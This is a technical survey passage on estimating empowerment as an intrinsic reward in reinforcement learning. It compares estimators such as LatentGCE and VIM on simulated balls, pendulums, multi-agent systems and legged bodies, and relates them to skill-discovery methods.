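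The estimator is described as unbiased, but this can hold only to the extent that the learned channel matches the real dynamics. The formula solves the maximisation exactly for the learned channel. If that channel is wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low, with no guarantee of the error's direction as there is with a variational bound.

Some researchers still use the Gaussian channel without learning a latent representation. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* linearizes the dynamics and applies water-filling to the result during planning. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does the same for several agents, using a matrix to select the relevant parts of the state. It also adds sensor noise to keep the capacity finite.

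### Evidence for bias and instability

The bias Zhao and colleagues describe follows from the bound, since an imperfect decoder always lowers the expected estimate. To see whether the error changes the ranking of states, they compared maps of estimated empowerment for two simple systems. In a box containing one ball, all the estimators gave high values in the middle and low values near the walls.

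On the harder pendulum task, Karl and colleagues' method and LatentGCE both produced empowerment maps similar to the reference solution, and the LatentGCE map was smoother. When the input was a pair of 64 by 64 images instead of an angle and a speed, LatentGCE still assigned high empowerment to the upright position, but VIM did not.

The reference solution somewhat favours LatentGCE because both rely on the same kind of channel. Zhao and colleagues calculated the solution by linearly approximating the pendulum's equations over three time steps and applying the Gaussian formula.

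The LatentGCE paper measured stability by training each estimator with ten random seeds and comparing the average empowerment across runs. It divided the standard deviation by the mean because the methods produced values on different scales. LatentGCE converged faster and varied less. This is evidence that it is consistent, but not that it is accurate, because an estimator could give the same wrong answer every time.

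In 2026, Ji and colleagues reimplemented VIM and LatentGCE and tested them on the same two systems. LatentGCE again found the regions of high empowerment and VIM did not, which gives the earlier result some independent support, although each map came from a single training run. Ji and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of both methods, because VIM has no published code and the public code for LatentGCE omits the version that learns latent descriptions. Implementation details may therefore explain some of VIM's poor performance. VIM closely matched the exact values in Mohamed and Rezende's small rooms, which suggests that its bound can work well when there are few actions and the agent can visit every state many times.

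### What the data leave out

All three estimators learn from the states that the agent has visited, and an untrained agent may never visit the ones with high empowerment. For example, a pendulum that starts out hanging down may have a motor too weak to lift it in one movement. Random torques push it both ways and largely cancel out, so the data contain many small swings near the bottom and almost nothing near the top. A decoder trained on these data has little basis for inferring which torques were applied near the upright position. The matrix G and a learned model's predictions for that position are also guesses extrapolated from other states.

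The policy can make errors in the empowerment estimate worse, because it determines which data the agent collects next. If the estimate for an unfamiliar region is too high, the agent goes there, collects data and corrects the error, but if it is too low, the agent stays away and the error can persist. Variational estimators are especially prone to these persistent underestimates, because a decoder with little training gives low estimates.

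Zhao and colleagues deal with the problem by alternating between collecting data and training, so that each improvement in the policy can add new states to the data. This was enough for their pendulum, where the empowerment map settled within about 200,000 steps and the policy within about a million.

Ji and colleagues doubt that this works as well for more complicated bodies. LatentGCE needs recordings of many different action sequences from the regions where empowerment is high, but a policy can visit those regions without trying many sequences there. If it has settled on one way of balancing, for example, the data contain little about what other actions would do from the same posture. The space of possible sequences also grows quickly with the number of motors. With four motors, a ten-step sequence consists of 40 numbers, and a few thousand recordings can cover only a tiny part of that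 space.

Existing recordings could supply some of the missing data. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first method for estimating maximal empowerment from a fixed dataset. It uses a set of skills instead of action sequences. Networks learn which states each skill would visit by using a recursive rule, in which the future from one state consists of that state followed by the future from the next. The rule needs only single recorded steps, so the method can combine parts of different recordings without running the skill. It also keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, where the data are more reliable. If no recording contains the upright pendulum, however, the dataset provides no evidence about it either.

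### Rewarding improvements in the estimate

Another response is to reward the agent for collecting the data that its estimator lacks. Jung and colleagues had already used empowerment in an agent that learned a model of its surroundings as it explored. They predicted the dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021) rewards the agent for experiences that improve its empowerment estimator, an improvement called empowerment gain.

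Under empowerment gain, a place stops being rewarding once the estimator has nothing more to learn there, so the agent moves on. An agent that maximises empowerment itself may instead settle in the best place it has found so far.

Rewarding empowerment also differs from rewarding surprise. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching a screen of random noise, because the noise is always surprising. Watching the screen does little for the agent's empowerment, because it cannot control the noise.

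Becker-Ehmck and colleagues tested the idea in simple grid worlds. The agent still sought out new states across the whole environment, but it concentrated on areas where it appeared to have more influence. It avoided traps that would limit its control and areas with more randomness.

The experiments on these grids provide little evidence about whether empowerment gain would solve the data problem for a walking robot. According to Garg and colleagues, the method computes empowerment directly, which requires a finite set of actions and an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. In the doctoral thesis *Latent State-Space Models for Control*, Becker-Ehmck (2022) describes this part of the work as still at "a theoretical and conceptual stage". The thesis's experiments with a real drone and a robot arm used learned dynamics models to reach assigned targets, not empowerment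 gain.

*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) later used the same name for a different quantity. It compares two learned models of the same environment: a full model, in which every variable can affect every other, and a causal model, which keeps only the connections that appear to be causal. The agent explores by seeking states where empowerment under the causal model most exceeds empowerment under the full model, and the data it collects there help refine the causal connections.

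## Simulated balls in a box

A ball in an empty box is one of the simplest continuous worlds used to test learned empowerment. A short calculation gives the approximate result that a correct estimator should produce there.

### What a wall costs

A simple example is a ball on a line that runs from 0 to 10, with a wall at each end. In each step the ball can move up to 1 unit in either direction, and its sensor can distinguish positions that differ by 0.1. From the middle of the line the ball can reach a stretch 2 units long, or about 20 distinguishable positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits. At a wall, pushing towards the wall leaves the ball where it is, so it can reach only about 10 positions, which gives 3.3 bits. A finer sensor would raise both values but leave the gap at one bit, because the wall would still halve the number of positions the ball can reach.

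The wall affects only positions from which the ball could reach it within the horizon, so many positions share the highest score:

| Horizon (steps) | Positions that share the highest score | Highest score (bits) | Score at a wall (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 5 only | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The plateau in the middle shrinks to a single point at five steps, when only the midpoint gives access to the whole line. It then widens, because more positions give access to both ends. At ten steps the whole line is one plateau.

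In two dimensions, the number of reachable positions is the product of the numbers along each axis. With a one-step horizon, a ball in the open can reach about 20 × 20 = 400 positions (8.6 bits), a ball against one wall 200 (7.6 bits), and a ball in a corner 100 (6.6 bits), so empowerment is two bits lower in a corner than in the open. Mohamed and Rezende's map of an empty grid room shows a similar pattern, with nearly uniform empowerment except close to the walls. An agent that seeks higher empowerment therefore has a reason to leave a wall, but little reason to prefer one part of the open area to another.

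### One ball

Karl and colleagues' single-ball experiment closely resembles this example in two dimensions. An action is a pair of numbers that the simulator adds to the ball's position, and the walls absorb any part of the movement directed into them. The agent observes only the ball's position. Unlike in the example, it has to learn from recorded data how the ball moves in the box.

For comparison, Karl and colleagues let a second ball choose its moves uniformly at random, and it tended to get stuck at the walls. If moves in every direction are equally likely, half of those made at a wall push into it. In a corner, a quarter have no effect and only another quarter take the ball away from both walls. The trained policy instead steered the ball towards the centre, where it had no preferred direction. They attribute this to the plateau, because the ball cannot reach a wall from the central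 region within the horizon.

The policy's score was the sum of one-step values along an imagined trajectory. These values drop only within a single move of a wall, but the policy steers away from walls from further off, probably because it is partly random. Its training includes a penalty for straying far from a standard normal distribution. Unlike a ball that starts in the centre, one that starts two moves from a wall may drift into it during the imagined trajectory and lose empowerment there.

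The ball spent its time in very similar places when the score was true ten-step empowerment instead of the sum. This supports using the sum, which takes less compute, although the two scores can agree more easily in an empty box because only the walls lower either of them.

The evidence consists of maps of where the ball went, with no average distances or success rates. Random control is also a weak baseline, and a one-line rule such as "move away from the nearest wall" would probably produce much the same map. The achievement was to get this behaviour from a learned model and a learned estimate of empowerment, without telling the agent to avoid walls.

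### Other estimators in the same box

Zhao and colleagues trained agents in a ball-in-a-box environment with LatentGCE, VIM and the method of Karl and colleagues, and measured the average squared distance from the centre during training. All three methods succeeded, as their empowerment maps of the box would suggest, since all the maps, including VIM's, were high in the middle.

In the 2026 check in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, however, LatentGCE recovered the maximum at the centre of the box and VIM did not. Ji and colleagues write that their results reproduce the behaviour Zhao and colleagues reported. That is true for the pendulum, but the box result contradicts the earlier one.

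The disagreement could be due to chance or to a difference in implementation, since each map comes from one training run and the version of VIM was reconstructed. The plateau also makes the location of the maximum an unreliable test. On the line with a three-step horizon, an error of 0.01 bits could move the highest point from 5 to 3, while the drop at the wall is a hundred times larger than that error. An estimator can therefore misplace the peak and still be accurate enough to keep a ball away from the walls. Ji and colleagues rescaled the values before plotting them, so the maps can be compared only by shape.

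Success in the box is also weak evidence that an estimator will work on harder systems. Every estimator succeeded in Zhao and colleagues' version, but only LatentGCE consistently balanced their pendulum. Failure in such a simple environment would be more informative than success, provided other researchers could repeat it with several training runs.

### Two tunnels

Zhao and colleagues also tried a box of 20 by 20 units, with a thick wall dividing it into two halves joined by two tunnels. The agent was a ball of radius 1 that could move up to half a unit along each axis per step. The middle tunnel was narrow but closer to a goal in the other half, and the right one was wider.

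LatentGCE gave low values in the corners and inside the tunnels. The middle tunnel was 10 units long, and a ball halfway along it could move at most 2.5 units towards either end within the five-step horizon, so it could not get out. The sides of the tunnel blocked most of its other movements.

In this experiment the agent did have a task, and its reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus its empowerment multiplied by a weight β. As the researchers raised β from 0 to 1/1600 and then 1/800, the agent increasingly preferred the wider tunnel, even though it took longer. They interpret this as attention to safety, reasoning that an agent with more possible futures has more ways to avoid a bad one. But nothing in the narrow tunnel could harm the ball, so the experiment shows that empowerment can change an agent's route, not whether the change would prevent accidents.

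The tunnels also show that a central position need not be in the geometric middle. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues measure centrality by travel time and prove a link between it and empowerment that earlier researchers had only observed. A spot beside the dividing wall may be near the middle of the box, yet it can take a long time to travel from there to anywhere on the other side.

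### Four balls with laser sensors

Karl and colleagues next put four balls in one box, with more complex control and sensing. An action was now a force, so it changed a ball's velocity first and its position only afterwards. Each ball received 44 numbers per step: two for its position, two for its velocity, and 40 laser measurements of the distance to the nearest surface in a given direction. The balls shared one learned model of the dynamics and one policy, but each chose its actions independently, based on its own readings.

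Compared with balls under random forces, the trained balls stayed further from the walls and closer to one another, but were less likely to collide. To compare this policy with the single-ball one, Karl and colleagues averaged the balls' actions at each position in the box, which evens out the effect of the other balls' positions. The average action pointed towards the centre, much as it had with one ball.

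The balls avoid collisions for the same reason they avoid walls, since a ball touching another cannot move freely in that direction. Their closeness has two possible causes. Four balls that all head for the centre will end up near one another even if none of them responds to the others. Karl and colleagues also argue that closeness is valuable in itself, because a ball's movements change its laser readings more when another ball is nearby.

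The geometry supports the second explanation. If the 40 beams are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart. When a ball moves 1 unit sideways, the direction to a neighbour 2 units away changes by about 27 degrees, or three beams. The direction to a neighbour 8 units away changes by 7 degrees, which is less than the gap between two beams.

The extra readings can increase a ball's empowerment even though it already senses its own position, because sensors and models are imprecise and a second noisy reading makes similar actions easier to tell apart. In a Gaussian channel whose signal has three times the power of the noise, one reading carries 1 bit. Two equally noisy, independent readings of the same signal carry ½ log₂ 7, or about 1.4 bits. In the four-ball experiment, the method calculates empowerment from the learned model's 16-number latent state, so changes in the laser readings count only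 if that state represents them.

Karl and colleagues did not train the balls without lasers, so it is not clear how much of the balls' closeness comes from the sensors and how much from their shared preference for the centre. Other experiments make it plausible that the sensors matter. Salge and colleagues' discs, which sensed only themselves, avoided an unpredictable neighbour, while Capdepuy and colleagues' agents, which sensed only how many others were nearby, clustered. The four balls sensed both themselves and their surroundings, and they stayed close without touching. But these worlds differ in many other ways, so training the four balls without lasers would be a much cleaner test.

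### Two pendulums and a flock

Each of the four balls treated the others as part of its surroundings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Shah, Polani and colleagues, instead includes every agent's influence on the others in the calculation. It uses no learned estimator because it linearises the known equations of motion around the path the system would follow if no agent acted. The calculation then treats each agent's actions as a signal received through its own future sensor reading, with the other agents' actions as noise.

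With two agents that each choose one number and sense one number, their formula reduces to

E = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / (N + h²Q))

where g is how strongly an agent's action affects its own reading, P is the power of its actions, and N is its sensor noise. The other agent's actions have power Q and affect the first agent's reading with strength h. If g²P is 3 and N is 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit of empowerment. If the other agent adds interference of h²Q = 2, this falls to half a bit.

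An agent that chooses a sequence of actions divides its power among them by water-filling. The best division may depend on interference from the other agents, which depends on how they divide their own power. The algorithm takes the agents in turn, finds the best division for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This gives a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its empowerment by changing only its own division. To act, each agent follows the gradient of its empowerment, assuming that the others will do nothing at that moment.

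The first system was a pair of pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent applied torque at its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. The horizon was 1.3 seconds. Shah and colleagues varied each agent's maximum torque and counted a pendulum as upright if it was within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent.

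The researchers call the second outcome cooperation, but it is cooperative only in its result, because each agent maximised its own empowerment and planned as if the other were passive. They also tested deliberate help by having the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum then reached the upright position over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

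The second system was a flock of 125 agents, based on a standard physics model in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues added a control that let each agent influence its own turning. Each agent sensed only its own heading. Without that control, the whole flock soon moved in one direction and average empowerment fell, because their neighbours' influence overrode the agents' own turns.

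When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock never agreed on a direction, but it was still organised. The agents first formed thin filaments and then a single band around the simulated space, whose edges wrap around. Within the band, two streams moved in opposite directions. Neighbours with opposite headings pull an agent in opposite ways, so the pulls may partly cancel and leave it freer to turn, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

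In another run, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. They aligned with one another, and the leader moved against them. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others became less free to choose a direction.

Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with one that Charlesworth and Turner simulated in 2019. The 2019 agents saw their neighbours through a simple artificial retina and tried to keep as many different future views available as possible. They stayed together, aligned their headings and avoided collisions, much like a flock of birds. Their objective is close to empowerment, but their behaviour was almost the reverse of the two opposing streams in Shah and colleagues' simulation. The sensors are a likely reason, since the 2019 agents had to influence what they saw of the group, while Shah and colleagues' agents had to influence only their own headings. The two models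 also differ in their actions and in how they calculate the score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensors.

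## Simulated balancing, standing and walking

Legged bodies are a harder test than balls because they can fall over and must coordinate several joints to walk. Karl and colleagues trained a simulated biped in 2017, and Zhao and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper in 2020, both with empowerment as the only reward. Both bodies stayed upright, but neither group reported that its body travelled.

### The biped

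The biped came from BipedalWalker, a standard simulated task in OpenAI Gym, a software library for reinforcement learning. It has a hull and two legs and moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. The policy sets four torques, one for each hip and knee. After each time step, the policy receives 24 numbers: the hull's angle, rate of rotation, and horizontal and vertical speeds; the angle and speed of each joint; whether each foot is touching the ground; and ten laser distance measurements.

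The task normally comes with a reward designed to produce walking. According to Gym's *BipedalWalker v2*, the walker earns more than 300 points for reaching the far end of the course, loses 100 if it falls, and loses a small amount for using its motors. Karl and colleagues discarded this reward. As with the balls, they trained the policy in a learned model to maximise summed one-step empowerment.

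The paper reports that the agent learned to balance. Its evidence is a series of snapshots of the walker on its feet, with no success rate, average time before a fall or comparison with random torques. The walker cannot fall sideways, so it may be able to stand still with its legs apart, and the snapshots do not show how much the policy was actively balancing it. Pushing the walker during the run would have been a better test.

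### Why a fall might reduce influence

Karl and colleagues argue that once a walker has tripped, its actions move only its legs. When it is standing, its feet press against the ground, so a torque at the knee also moves the hull. The action then affects more of the sensor readings, which makes it easier to tell apart from other actions.

The Gaussian channel gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose one motor of a fallen walker affects only the speed of its own joint, and this signal has three times the power of the noise. The motor then conveys ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. If the walker is upright and the same torque also affects two hull readings, each with equal signal and noise power, the total is ½ log₂(1 + 3 + 1 + 1), or about 1.29 bits.

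But a leg that supports the body's weight is harder to move than one in the air. If standing reduced the joint's own signal from three times the noise to the same level as the noise, the total would be ½ log₂(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), which is 1 bit again, and the upright posture would have no advantage. The explanation is therefore plausible, but whether it holds depends on the body and its sensors. Karl and colleagues published empowerment maps for the pendulum but not for the biped, so they did not directly confirm that the biped's empowerment dropped after a fall.

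If empowerment did drop after a fall, summing the scores over an imagined trajectory would reward the policy for preventing falls in advance, because every state after the fall would contribute a low score. The score for a single step might not do so, since a step in BipedalWalker lasts a fiftieth of a second and a walker that is starting to tip may still have plenty of influence over the next one.

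### Why the biped had little reason to walk

The 24 readings do not include the walker's position along the course. On level ground, a walker at the start and one halfway along receive the same readings and have the same empowerment, so travelling between the two places does not increase it. The actual course is slightly uneven, which may produce small differences.

Adding a position sensor might not change this. Like a ball in the middle of its box, a walker on a long, flat course has much the same options wherever it stands. A torque also has very little effect on position within the fiftieth of a second that each one-step score covers.

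A longer horizon could make the ability to walk valuable, because an upright walker could then reach many more positions than a fallen one. But a walker standing in a posture from which it could set off in either direction may maximize its empowerment by staying there. Walking would increase its empowerment only if it led to a place with more options, or if a moving body had more influence than a still one.

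### From a pendulum to a hopper

Both groups used swinging a pendulum up from rest as a basic check, and both report that their trained policies got it upright and kept it there. Zhao and colleagues tested LatentGCE on a wider range of systems:

| System | What the agent observed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a box | Position | VIM and the method of Karl and colleagues | All three stayed near the centre |
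| Pendulum | Angle and speed | VIM and the method of Karl and colleagues | Only LatentGCE balanced it consistently |
| Pendulum from images | Two frames of 64 by 64 pixels | VIM | LatentGCE balanced it; VIM scored the upright position too low |
| Cart-pole | Position and speed of the cart, angle and speed of the pole | Two task rewards | Similar final performance |
| Hopper | 11 numbers describing posture and motion | Random actions | LatentGCE kept it standing |

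The pendulum result conflicts with the earlier paper by Karl and colleagues, who say their policy reliably swings the pendulum up. A difference in training may explain this. Karl and colleagues trained their policy by backpropagating through the pendulum's known equations, whereas Zhao and colleagues say that variational methods use the bound as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. If Zhao and colleagues trained their version of the earlier method without backpropagating through the dynamics, they removed one of its main advantages.

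The cart-pole experiment has the most demanding comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained one agent on empowerment, one on a reward of −θ², where θ is the pole's angle from the vertical, and one on a reward of 1 whenever the pole was within 18 degrees of upright. They then measured the average squared angle, which the −θ² reward directly penalises. The empowerment agent still learned about as fast as the −θ² agent and ended with similar performance.

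LatentGCE needed less data than the variational methods, but still a lot for a physical machine. Its pendulum policy took about a million steps to settle, which is almost 14 hours of continuous movement at 0.05 seconds per step, the usual setting for Gym's pendulum.

### The standing hopper

The hopper is the only legged body in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. It has a torso, a single leg with a foot, and three motors, and it moves in a vertical plane like the biped. The researchers computed its empowerment over 64 steps, so each sequence of actions consists of 192 numbers. The network compressed these to 32 before estimating their effect on the final state.

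This horizon is about half a second at the simulator's default of 0.008 seconds per step. An upright hopper can reach many different postures in that time, even with an action sequence fixed in advance. A much longer open-loop horizon might favour standing less, because most fixed sequences would eventually end in a fall.

Nearly all of the agent's foresight came from the score, which covered the following half second. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.5, so a reward ten steps ahead had only about a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. The policy was in effect optimized for a higher score within the next few steps. The biped's foresight came instead from its policy, which added up one-step scores over a longer trajectory.

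In the evaluation, the trained hopper kept its torso at a height of about 1, while a hopper taking random actions fell over. The starting height in Gym is 1.25, so the trained hopper was probably bending its leg or leaning. The evaluation lasted 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds at the default setting. A badly controlled hopper can fall in that time, but such a short test is little evidence of whether the trained one could have stood for a minute.

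Zhao and colleagues expected the hopper to favour standing because it could then move freely to the left or right. They do not report that it used this freedom. They also did not train VIM or Karl and colleagues' method on the hopper, so the advantage of LatentGCE over variational bounds on the pendulum may not hold for legged bodies.

### Episodes that end with a fall

Many walking simulators end a training run, called an episode, when the body falls. This rule can produce balance without help from empowerment. Suppose a poor empowerment estimator gives every state a score of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that falls after 50 steps collects a total discounted reward of 39.5, while one that stands for 200 steps collects 86.6. The agent would learn to stay up even though its reward contained no information about posture.

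True empowerment is never negative, so it always gives the agent this incentive to avoid falling when a fall ends the episode. A reward that is often negative can have the opposite effect, because ending the episode early avoids further negative reward.

BipedalWalker ends an episode when the hull touches the ground, and Karl and colleagues mention no change to this rule. The rule probably did not reward balance in the way just described, because they trained the policy on imagined trajectories of a fixed length, which continue whether or not the walker falls. But it could still have affected the result. Recordings that stop at a fall contain almost nothing about how a fallen walker moves, so the model would have had to extrapolate how much influence the walker had after falling. And if the demonstrations used the same rule, any policy's run would have shown the hull off the ground until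 the last frame.

The hopper provides better evidence. In Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, a hopper's episode ends by default when its height or angle leaves a permitted range. Zhao and colleagues instead fixed every episode at 200 steps, so a hopper that fell collected rewards for as long as one that stood. The preference for standing must therefore have come from differences in the estimated empowerment.

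The default rule also matters for other bodies. In Walker2d, another two-legged simulation, Gymnasium ends the episode if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 or the torso tilts more than 1 radian. An empowerment agent that balanced under these conditions would need to be compared with an agent that received a constant reward at every step.

### Balance from avoiding surprise

Even without early endings, other rewards can teach a body to balance. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise, meaning to seek states that resemble those they have already experienced in the current episode. For the simulated humanoid, the method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for every reading s. Up to a constant, the reward is

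r = −Σ [ln σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)]

The first term favours readings that vary little, and the second penalises departures from the average. For a single reading with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a value at the mean gives a reward of 2.3, while a value of 0.5 gives −10.2. A fall changes many readings at once, so it can greatly reduce the reward. The policy also receives the running averages, so it can learn to build up a stable set of experiences.

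The humanoid moved in a vertical plane, and Berseth and colleagues placed it in situations that would normally knock it over. They trained it 12 times in each and counted a fall whenever any part other than its feet touched the ground, or when it dropped at least 5 metres below its platform:

- On a cliff, it started in a random pose and slid towards the edge at 1 metre a second. It learned to brace itself against the ground and stop.
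- On a pedestal, random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. It learned to stay on top.
- On a treadmill, the platform carried it backwards at 1 metre a second. It learned to jump forwards, which kept it on the platform for longer.

In all three cases, the trained humanoid fell less often. Agents rewarded for novelty instead jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill.

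Berseth and colleagues repeated the experiments with fixed-length episodes. The agents still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, but they had difficulty on the treadmill. The researchers met the opposite problem in a shooting game, where agents learned to die as soon as possible because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting state. To prevent this, they had to make the agents invulnerable during training.

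Empowerment and surprise minimisation can thus lead to the same behaviour in a body that starts upright. Their effects differ more clearly when the body starts on the ground. Lying still is predictable, so an agent that minimises surprise has little reason to get up if nothing disturbs it. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their method may find trivial solutions in such static environments. An agent that maximises empowerment should try to stand if it has more influence when upright.

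The pendulum and cart-pole experiments come close to this test. A pendulum at rest is already in its most predictable position, so avoiding surprise would not explain why an agent swings it up. BipedalWalker and the hopper both start upright, and neither study shows a fallen body getting back on its feet. Several different rewards could produce the biped's balance. Training the same body with empowerment, surprise minimisation and a constant reward, starting both from the ground and from standing, would distinguish between these explanations.

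Surprise minimisation did not produce good walking either. On the treadmill, the humanoid developed a better gait only when Berseth and colleagues added a reward for novelty, which led it to try more movements.

### Faster learning with a task reward

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, did train bodies that walked, but they gave them a task reward as well. They used MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research, and bodies that included a hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. In one of their two methods, the agent receives

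αR + β [ln q(a | s′, s) − ln π(a | s)]

at each step, where R is the task reward and q is the decoder. A single policy π both controls the agent and serves as the source distribution. The other method learns empowerment with a separate policy and adds it as a bonus for visiting high-scoring states. Both methods use one-step empowerment, with α set to 10 and β to 0.1.

Over ten training runs for each task, the first method sped up early learning for the ant, and the second did so for the hopper and the humanoid. Neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. The −ln π term in the formula also rewards randomness, so the main difference from soft actor-critic is the decoder term, and adding it did not always help. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that the two rewards can conflict, since a state that is good for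 the task may have low empowerment.

The task reward is enough to explain why these bodies walked. In Gym, the hopper's task reward is a bonus for staying healthy plus a reward for moving forwards, minus a penalty for using the motors. Empowerment may have helped the body stay upright early in training, while the task reward led it to move forwards. Leibfried and colleagues report no MuJoCo run with α = 0, which would have shown what empowerment did alone. They tried that setting in grid worlds, where open areas received high values and corners and dead ends received low ones.

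### Recent work

Research on empowerment in 2025 and 2026 has mostly studied other kinds of behaviour. The systems in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* can balance and align, but they have no legs. The main exception is the four-legged ant that Ji and colleagues trained with their skill-based method. Its legs give it a wide, stable base, so it is a better test of whether an empowered agent will travel than of whether it can balance.

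## The 2026 comparison on an ant, a ball, blocks and Crafter

The biped and the hopper stayed upright but did not travel. Since 2018, researchers had trained other simulated bodies to perform behaviours that could be told apart, instead of seeking states with high empowerment, and these bodies had learned to run, hop and flip without a task reward. In October 2026 Ji and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). They compared it with VIM and LatentGCE on a four-legged ant and a robotic gripper, and also tested it in the survival game Crafter.

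### Training recognisable behaviours

A skill-learning agent receives a code z at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. A decoder infers the code from the states the agent reaches, and the agent earns more when the decoder gives the right code a high probability. In Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), Gregor and colleagues used the reward

r = ln q(z | s₀, s_f) − ln p(z)

where s₀ and s_f are the first and last states, p(z) is the probability of drawing the code, and q is the decoder's probability for it. One of their grid worlds had 30 equally likely codes. If the decoder is certain of the right code, the reward is ln 30, or 3.4 nats. If it gives the right code a probability of 1/2, the reward is 2.7 nats, and if it spreads its probability evenly, the reward is zero. The skills therefore earn more by ending in different places. In the grid they learned to do so, although after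 each step there was a one-in-five chance of a random push.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to legged bodies. Its method, DIAYN, applies the decoder to every state in a run, so the agent gets a reward at each step. It also keeps all codes equally likely throughout training. VIC learns to draw successful codes more often, which gives the others less practice, and on a simulated running body it soon used only a handful of skills. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. This pushes the skills apart, because a highly random skill is recognisable only if it stays far from the others.

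A hopper trained with DIAYN learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. An ant learned to jump and walk along curves, but never in a straight line. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, approached mutual information from the other side. In their method, DADS, a network predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward is

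r = ln [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, z̃) over random skills z̃ ]

If the network gives the next state a probability density of 0.8 under the agent's own skill and 0.1 on average under random skills, the reward is ln 8, or 2.1 nats. A skill gets a high reward if its effects are predictable and differ from those of other skills. Predictable skills are also easy to plan with. A planner could use the network's predictions to choose the next skill, so a simulated humanoid followed a series of goals without further training.

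None of these rewards depends on how far apart the behaviours are. An ant that holds one leg at 30 slightly different angles can earn as much as an ant that runs in 30 directions, as long as the decoder can tell the angles apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, blame this for the simple, static behaviours that such methods often produce. They measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. A network φ places the states in a latent space where consecutive states are at most 1 apart, and the reward for each step is

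r = z · (φ(s′) − φ(s))

If z has length 1, the agent can earn 200 over 200 steps only by moving as fast as possible in the direction of z throughout. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, and only METRA learned to move a four-legged body and a humanoid around using camera images. However, METRA's objective replaces mutual information with a quantity based on distance, so it does not estimate empowerment.

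### Why a skilled agent need not seek empowerment

An agent that maximises potential empowerment should avoid diving, because a hopper has few options after a dive. A skill learner such as DIAYN has no reason to avoid it, because its decoder can easily distinguish a dive from a hop. Zhao and colleagues' hopper, which sought potential empowerment, stood still, while the DIAYN hopper moved about and sometimes threw itself to the ground.

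The two objectives are easy to confuse because they use the same mathematics. Eysenbach and colleagues write that DIAYN can be interpreted as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills. In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call this kind of training "variational empowerment", although it raises only effective empowerment.

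In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) describe a state's empowerment as the logarithm of the largest number of distinct skills the agent can execute from it. A skill is distinct if it targets outcomes that no other skill targets.

They disagree with Park and colleagues about why earlier methods learned so little. They think mutual information is a good enough objective and blame the decoder. It trains on the agent's current skills, so it misidentifies skills in a new, more varied set and underestimates their diversity. The agent then has little incentive to change.

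Their own decoders also take the parameters of the skill policy into account, which keeps the estimate accurate as the skills change. Levy and colleagues tested this in small rooms with skills that lasted seven actions. One comparison was with contrastive successor features (CSF), a recent skill learner related to METRA. These are the estimated sizes of the skill sets, in nats:

| Environment | Levy and colleagues | VIC | DIAYN | CSF |
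|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, observed as coordinates | 8.0 | 4.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Room, observed as images | 5.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pushing an object, observed as images | 6.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

Mutual information cannot be negative, so a negative entry means the lower bound was loose. In the first room, 8.0 nats corresponds to about 2,980 skills, and VIC's 4.1 nats to about 60. When the researchers removed the policy's parameters from their decoders, their result in that room also fell to 4.1 nats, which supports their explanation.

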